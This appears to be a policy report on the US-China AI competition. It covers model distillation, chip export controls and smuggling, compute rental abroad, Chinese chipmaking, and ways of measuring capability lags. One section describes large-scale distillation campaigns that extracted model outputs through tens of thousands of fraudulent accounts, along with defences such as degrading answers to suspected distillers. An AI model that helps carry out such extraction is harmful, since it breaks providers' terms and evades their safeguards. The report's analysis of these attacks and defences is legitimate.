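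On a test of 10,000 digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was trained using the probabilities the large one assigned to each digit, it made 74. In another trial, the smaller network's training images included no 3s. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after its general bias against answering "3" was corrected.

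A company that sells access to a closed language model normally sends back only the text, not the full set of probabilities. An outsider who wants to distil it has to write questions, collect the answers, discard the bad ones, and train a student to predict what is left, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss is then

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the token the teacher actually wrote at position t. This is the ordinary way of fine-tuning a language model, and Epoch AI notes that calling it distillation is strictly a misuse of the word. The student sees one choice at each step instead of the teacher's probabilities for tens of thousands of possible tokens. If it saw enough answers to the same question, these choices would on average teach it the same probabilities, so the main cost of having only text is that the student needs more of it. An advantage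 is that the two models don't need to divide text into the same tokens.

Chinese researchers have openly described training models on the output of American ones. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, cites this project among others. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive question.

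### What a student learns and what it misses

Distillation works well for skills that show up fully in the answer, such as solving a maths problem step by step. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also used R1's answers to train several smaller models built on Qwen2.5. Epoch AI gives their scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (graduate science) |
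|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on the easier maths test but lost almost two-thirds of it on competition problems. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on 800,000 written samples, although Epoch AI says DeepSeek trained these models on R1's probabilities. Based on the paper's account, the results are a fair guide to what an outsider could do with text alone, provided the text includes the teacher model's full reasoning. American companies generally hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

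Factual knowledge transfers less well, because a few million answers can't contain everything the teacher knows and a small student has less room to store it. Students can also seem more capable than they are. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but closer tests showed that the students had picked up ChatGPT's confident style and barely improved on tasks their training examples didn't cover.

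The training goal also sets a limit. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities exactly match the teacher's, so training does not push the student beyond the teacher. A developer can exceed this limit by keeping only answers it has checked, combining several teachers, or adding reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, but the improvement then comes from the developer's work and compute. In DeepSeek's R1 paper, distillation took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.6% on AIME, while large-scale reinforcement learning on the same base model reached 47%. DeepSeek judged distillation more economical, but thought that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

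### The accusations against Chinese companies

Just Security traces the dispute back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. After DeepSeek released R1, the presidential adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation.

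Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies mostly sought Claude's skills in coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, so Claude's output could guide a model's reinforcement learning as well as provide text to imitate. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks.

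On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies say distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies accept that distillation is also a legitimate technique, but allege, among other things, that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

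The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than that the government ordered them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

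The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That may be true, but the evidence is thin. SecureWorld lists the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and R1, but most of them, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after the original V3 and R1 and could only have helped with later updates. Of the listed models, only some versions of GPT-4 are old enough to have contributed to the training run that the $5.6 million covers.

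### How much of China's progress it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design (AsiaOne carried both views). When American officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

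The Chinese officials are right that the technique is standard. American laboratories distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and distillation is not illegal. The American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers also building products on Chinese open models, although the Chinese companies had published those models for anyone to use.

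Epoch AI made the most careful attempt to measure how much compute distillation saves, though it warned that its evidence was patchy. On the MATH test, for example, distilling R1 into Qwen models reduced the compute needed for initial training by a factor of a hundred or more. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

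The amount of text seems sufficient for distillation. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples came to around 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. On the same assumption, the DeepSeek traffic that Anthropic detected comes to only 1.5 billion tokens, so Claude can't have been DeepSeek's main source unless Anthropic missed most of the traffic.

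In the formula for delay, cutting costs by a factor of d shortens the follower's wait by ln d / ln(gb) years. If distillation cuts costs to a quarter, while costs also fall threefold each year and the follower's budget stays flat, the follower gains about 1.3 years. That is more than half of the 2.1 years that export controls would add if they raised costs tenfold. But the follower would probably distil even if it could buy all the chips it wanted, so the controls would still set it back by the full 2.1 years.

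Anthropic defends export controls by arguing that much of China's rapid progress, which people wrongly treat as proof that the controls have failed, came from distilling American models, and that distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips. The first claim is plausible, but the second is weaker because training on a distilled dataset can take relatively little compute. By the rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek-V3, training a model of that size on 100 billion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the compute used in V3's main training run. Chips limit a distiller mainly because it needs a strong base model first and a lot of reinforcement learning afterwards.

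Calling distillation "the main reason" therefore goes further than the public evidence. The number of exchanges shows how hard these companies tried, but nobody outside them has compared a Chinese model with the same model trained without answers from American models. Distillation also can't explain DeepSeek's efficient designs, which even Chris McGuire, a strong supporter of export controls, called "real engineering achievements" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Distillation probably matters most for coding and other long tasks, the skills that Moonshot and MiniMax targeted.

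### Attempts to stop it

Existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June, so most of the work of preventing it has fallen to the companies. Anthropic built software to detect suspicious patterns of use, tightened its checks on new accounts and began sharing information with other laboratories. The September advisory suggested going further by giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. A student model trained on those answers would learn less, and its developer might not know why. But an ordinary customer who makes many similar requests could be mistaken for a distiller and also get worse answers without knowing it.

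Uren expects such measures to have little effect. Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists pay resellers for access to American models that they can't buy directly, and some resellers then sell records of the conversations to AI developers. The trade in access would exist even without distillers. Penalties against particular companies might work better, and Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations has proposed imposing financial sanctions and adding companies to the Entity List. In June, however, the Trump administration held back from listing more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

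The first sign that the defences were working came in late November. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but did not. A person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report. The same person thought that new American limits on overseas computing power could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it loses all its overseas computing power, so its forecast is weak evidence about the effect of the distillation safeguards.

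This is one anonymous account of one late model, and AI companies often miss their own deadlines. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4 instead of GLM-5.5, building it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, the delay has set the company back less than the missed date suggests.

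## How restricted buyers obtain computing power

Distillation reduces the compute a follower needs, but Z.ai and its rivals still need access to chips. Chinese AI companies can buy foreign chips weak enough to be legal, get banned ones through middlemen in other countries, rent computing power abroad, or buy chips made in China. They do all of these at once, and when one gets harder, they rely more on the others.

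Analysts often add up different chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 on 8-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The figures imply that legal imports and domestic production together supplied about 1.2 million.

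### Chips designed to stay under the limit

Under the AI chip rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if its total processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 was slightly over the first threshold and exactly at the second. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

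| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Status for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 | On open sale until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | On open sale until October 2023 |
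| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | On open sale until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

Chinese companies bought these chips in large numbers. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, and another $4 billion of chips for delivery in 2024. Two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped link speed as a criterion, so the A800 and H800 needed licences because of their performance scores alone.

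Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule. It took the H100's silicon and disabled most of its arithmetic capacity, which lowered the score to 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. The rule also covers data-centre chips that score 1,600 or more and have a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20's density is only about 2.9 because it kept the H100's large area of 814 square millimetres.

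Nvidia had no reason to weaken anything the rule didn't measure. The H20's links are as fast as the H100's, and its memory is faster. Faster memory helps it run language models, which must fetch their weights from memory for each word they generate. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or around 220,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, before the United States stopped the sales. That is about 1.5 million chips at roughly $12,000 each.

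In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. The restrictions now covered each of the features that Nvidia had kept. US officials allowed H20 sales again that summer, but by then Beijing had begun to discourage Chinese companies from buying the chip.

The January 2026 policy on the H200 lets BIS license a strong chip under conditions, instead of leaving a weak one uncontrolled. The text in the Federal Register requires the exporter to show that American customers can still get the chip and that the sales won't take factory capacity away from them. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to users in the United States. The Chinese buyer also has to screen its customers so that a forbidden organisation can't use the chips remotely.

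Beijing has limited these sales at least as much as Washington has. It discouraged state-linked firms from adopting the H200, according to The Cipher Brief. Reuters found that in November 2026 Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong (cited in Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Those chips have nearly three times the computing power of all the H20s China had imported before the April 2025 ban. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it holds some licences.

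Chinese officials have raised security concerns about American chips, but they also want to protect demand for Chinese ones. If Alibaba can buy as many H200s as it likes, it has little reason to help Huawei improve a worse product.

### Diversion through third countries

Diversion often starts with a lawful sale. A manufacturer sells servers to a company in a country where the sale is allowed, and that company or a later buyer sends them on to China. Chinese law doesn't prohibit selling the chips, so dealers there can advertise them openly.

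The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They estimate that these chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

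Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. Journalists had found several dozen sellers, so they assumed there were roughly 38 to 150, each selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The resulting totals range from under 8,000 chips a year to 1.8 million. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a dealer can advertise chips it doesn't have.

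Epoch AI combined this count of sellers with a count of known cases. It added up the chips that indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025 described as diverted or missing, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the figure to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The adjusted case count gave a median of about 530,000, and the count of sellers gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

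The largest source of uncertainty is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI assumed between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for almost 90% of the known total. In one, an indictment accuses employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, but it explicitly traces only $510 million of that hardware to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

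Epoch AI's result is close to earlier estimates, which is only weak confirmation because its count of sellers is partly based on the CNAS model. A third estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

The highest recent estimate, from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could run around 1.2 million H100s, before allowing for cooling. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the total computing power could be greater. SemiAnalysis's figure is well above Epoch AI's median estimate, but it covers most of an additional year. SemiAnalysis relies partly on private data that it sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check the total.

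The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese factory sends a server to Malaysia and a Malaysian company sells it to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. An ordinary office server not subject to export controls would produce the same mismatch, so the gap alone doesn't prove smuggling.

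SemiAnalysis therefore looked at prices. In the data for Malaysia and Indonesia, the average server cost $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server and about as much as one full of AI chips. SemiAnalysis concludes that at least $11 billion of AI servers reached China this way in 2026. At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight.

The price evidence is fairly strong, but an expensive server isn't necessarily illegal. Some H200s had licences in 2026, and a customs form may count a whole rack of ordinary machines as one unit. The data can also miss smuggling, because a server declared as another product won't appear under the right heading. SemiAnalysis itself believes the largest source is the re-export of chips from the United States, which these figures don't capture.

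Price seems to be a minor obstacle for Chinese buyers. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip, about twice the $25,000 that Epoch AI uses as the manufacturer's price. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips weren't much more expensive than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Even if smuggling doubles a follower's costs, the delay formula gives only about eight months, assuming costs fall threefold a year and the budget stays flat. Quantity is a bigger obstacle, because a company that needs 50,000 matching chips in one building may not find them at any price.

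American enforcement has been thin. In 2025 BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. The year before, it reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on staff. Grunewald and Fist calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the bureau's annual budget for enforcing export controls. They recommended equipping chips to transmit their location. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that this could make smuggling negligible.

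### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing chips were not necessarily smuggled, and Epoch AI discounted the case heavily.

In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Nvidia says that the government never put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent a formal letter requiring a licence. If so, officials had suspicions for some time without using these powers. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that members of both parties now want to know why.

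Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had denied that chips were reaching China, but he changed his position in an 11-hour interview with House committees on 1 December 2026. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "regretfully" he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. He also said that it had found no proof against Megaspeed (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

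On 8 December the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes the charges, which no court has yet tested.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it couldn't buy. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stay in the data centre, and the customer sends in data and gets results back.

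Since November 2023 a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries elsewhere. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) summarises. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't buy a cluster of H100s without a licence, but it could rent one from a Malaysian owner.

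Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the rules changed, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this supply would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls the chips that go into a data centre, but still doesn't treat renting computing power as an export. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as a combined performance score of 12 million, in one data centre or in several linked to work as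 one.

The limit of 12 million allows about 760 H200s, which score 15,832 each. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score, so a cluster that size would be nearly three times the limit. But 760 H800s could do the 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's training in about five months. The limit therefore makes it hard to rent a cluster for training a frontier model, but still allows renters to repeat the frontier training runs of two years ago.

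The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Data centres that already serve them above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because it considers them less dangerous. Data centre operators may find it hard to verify that a customer uses the chips only for recommender systems.

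Two other parts of the rule cover diversion and chipmaking. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American and the seller files the required reports. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there too high.

The rule also tightens checks on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry already has to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless it can show otherwise, and it now has fewer ways to show this when the designer is from a restricted country. Before the rule, Huawei used shell companies to get about two million pieces of AI processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, according to congressional testimony cited by The Cipher Brief.

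The November rule had effects within days. Tencent said it might take longer to develop a future model, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data centre plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance. Nanos and colleagues write that some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

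Washington can cut off rented computing power, which it can't do with smuggled chips. If a company lost 30% of its computing power, the same capability would in effect cost it 1.43 times as much. With a flat budget and costs falling threefold a year, the company would reach that capability about four months later. The loss would be larger for start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax, which own few chips, and it would grow if the companies also missed the expansion that the Institute for Progress expected.

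The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because no chip leaves the country. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build one there and use it from abroad.

### Chips made in China

Huawei's Ascend series and processors from Beijing-based Cambricon are the main Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Both companies design chips but depend on others to make them, chiefly Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry.

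A foundry prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines required for the finest circuits, and the Netherlands does not let it sell them to China. SMIC uses older machines whose light has a longer wavelength. It can still print fine lines by exposing each layer several times with slightly different patterns, but every extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors.

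Errors do the most damage to large chips. If defects fall at random, the yield, or the share of chips that work, is approximately

yield = e^(−DA),

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Suppose that D is 0.1. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 90%, and an AI processor of 6 square centimetres has a yield of 55%. If the extra exposures double D to 0.2, the phone chip's yield only falls to 82%, but the AI chip's falls to 30%. About 90 AI chips of that size fit on a standard wafer, so the foundry gets 27 good ones instead of 49. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that Huawei's yield had reached nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier.

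Estimates of output are rough, and some conflict. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. A 910C has about 80% of an H100's peak speed, so the planned output equals about 480,000 H100s, which is less than the shipment of H200s that Beijing was holding up in Hong Kong.

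Past output also overstates what China can make alone. Each 910C contains two large pieces of silicon, so the two million pieces Huawei got from TSMC would be enough for about a million chips. SMIC has to replace that supply from its own lines. SMIC was running at 98% of capacity in late 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Its total capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September, according to figures in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), but that total includes simpler chips for cars and appliances.

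Memory may be an even tighter limit. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Three companies outside China make nearly all of it, and US export controls have covered it since December 2024. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping some from a source it didn't name.

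In early December Huawei presented its planned Ascend 960DT to potential customers and asked them to supply their own high-bandwidth memory. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* that the company has designed a new kind of high-bandwidth memory with twice as many data connections as the latest industry standard. Huawei's researchers will describe the design at a conference in February, but the company still needs a manufacturer for it.

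Chinese chips are more useful for running models than for training them. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable models that Chinese developers had trained on their own by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Running a model takes less coordination between processors than training one, and Ascend and Cambricon chips already handle much of that work. Free software now lets DeepSeek's V4-Pro run on several Huawei systems.

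### Do export controls speed up substitution?

Critics say the controls have given China the chip industry they were meant to prevent. A Chinese company that could buy Nvidia's best chips would have little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker ones and less mature software. Without that option, the company buys from Huawei, which funds Huawei's research and helps it find faults in its products. India likewise developed its Param computers after the United States restricted its access to supercomputers.

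Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s while they could, so many evidently preferred Nvidia. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Spending on chipmaking equipment rose more than 53% in early 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that, after the November 2026 rule, experts told AFP the new restrictions gave Beijing another reason to speed up work on its own chips.

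However, China wanted its own chips long before 2022. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and an industry estimate puts state support from that year to 2030 at well over $150 billion. Huawei released its first Ascend processor for training AI in 2019. Beijing has also blocked or discouraged purchases of American chips that Washington was willing to allow, so lifting the controls would not have removed the push for substitutes. The controls may have strengthened that push by showing that supply could stop at any time.

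Market share is a poor test of the argument. In June 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described the two companies as set to dominate sales for AI servers, and Tom's Hardware reported a stronger forecast in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But Nvidia had 55% of the Chinese market in 2025. If it left and nobody replaced its chips, the remaining suppliers' share would rise from 45% to 100% even if they made no more processors than before.

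Total output is a better test, and it depends on more than demand. SMIC's advanced lines are already full, so additional orders mostly lengthen the wait. To make many more chips, SMIC needs better machines, and equipment controls prevent it from buying the best ones. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that Ren's target wasn't credible for leading-edge chips. Sanders expects China to build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually, and thinks enforcing the equipment controls is the most important way to delay it.

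Controls on chips and equipment therefore work best together. If the United States withheld only chips, it would give Chinese manufacturers a protected market and let them buy the tools to supply it. The equipment controls still keep them from meeting that market's demand.

A related claim is that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek's work on V3 supports part of it. The H800's slow links left processors waiting for data, so DeepSeek's engineers assigned 20 of the chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic and arranged the calculations to hide the delays. Much of this impressive engineering made up for a handicap that an American laboratory with H100s didn't have. Other DeepSeek methods, such as its way of using less memory, would help any developer, and American rivals can use them because the company publishes them.

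The formula for delay shows how much scarcity would have to speed up efficiency gains to offset a control. Suppose that a capability costs ten times a follower's budget, costs fall threefold a year, and a control makes everything three times as expensive. The control adds a year to a wait of 2.1 years. If scarcity made costs fall 3.5-fold a year instead, the added delay would shrink to about seven months. To cancel it, costs would have to fall fivefold a year. Chinese developers would need to keep improving much faster than before, in ways they wouldn't have found with more chips, and nobody has shown that they have done so.

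## How far followers trail the frontier

By late 2026, most measurements put followers' best released models two to eight months behind the frontier. These figures come from two comparisons that people often confuse. One is between open-weight and closed models, and measures how soon a capability becomes available to anyone with suitable hardware. The other is between Chinese and American models, and measures the gap that US officials hope to widen with export controls.

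The two comparisons overlap because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. But Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, is open and American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the leading open model in July 2024, so the average lag of open models since then is a poor estimate of China's lag.

### Reading a lag off a graph

The usual way to measure a lag is to take a follower's score and find how much earlier the frontier first reached it. On a graph of scores over time, this is the horizontal distance between the two curves. The vertical distance is the difference in scores on a given day.

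Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the first publicly available closed model to score that high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed and nobody had released a better open model. The gap in scores that day was 31 points, because the newest closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

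A follower's lag grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases something better, so the lag measured on release day is at its lowest.

Frontier scores rise in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two frontier models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) handled this by measuring the lag from both models. On one index, Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026, scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex of 5 February and below its GPT-5.4 Pro of 5 March, which puts the lag between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Another method is to draw a trend line through each side's best models and measure the distance between the lines. This smooths out the jumps but also hides sudden changes of pace.

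### CAISI's scoring model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. To combine many tests into one score, it borrows a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

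p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), work out as e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, δ cancels, and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂) however hard the task is. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results at once, then stretches the scale so that 200 points mean three times the odds:

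ratio of odds = 3^(difference in points / 200).

CAISI (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. At three times the odds per 200 points, this 460-point gap is an odds ratio of about 12 (3^(460/200)). Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 16. A later CAISI report describes the scale as ten times the odds per 400 points, which would make the ratio 14. The two estimates differ because 200 points would then mean 3.16 times the odds, which the first calculation rounds to 3.

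GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which doesn't mean it solves 12 times as many tasks. If DeepSeek's model has a 10% chance on some task, its odds are 1 to 9, and 12 times those odds gives GPT-5.5 a chance of about 57%. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5's chance is above 99%. The gap is therefore easier to see on hard tests than on easy ones. DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a high-school mathematics contest, but they scored 32% and 71% on a set of hacking challenges.

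The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. A model that is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither skill well. The result also depends on CAISI's decision to weight five subject areas equally.

### Open models against closed ones

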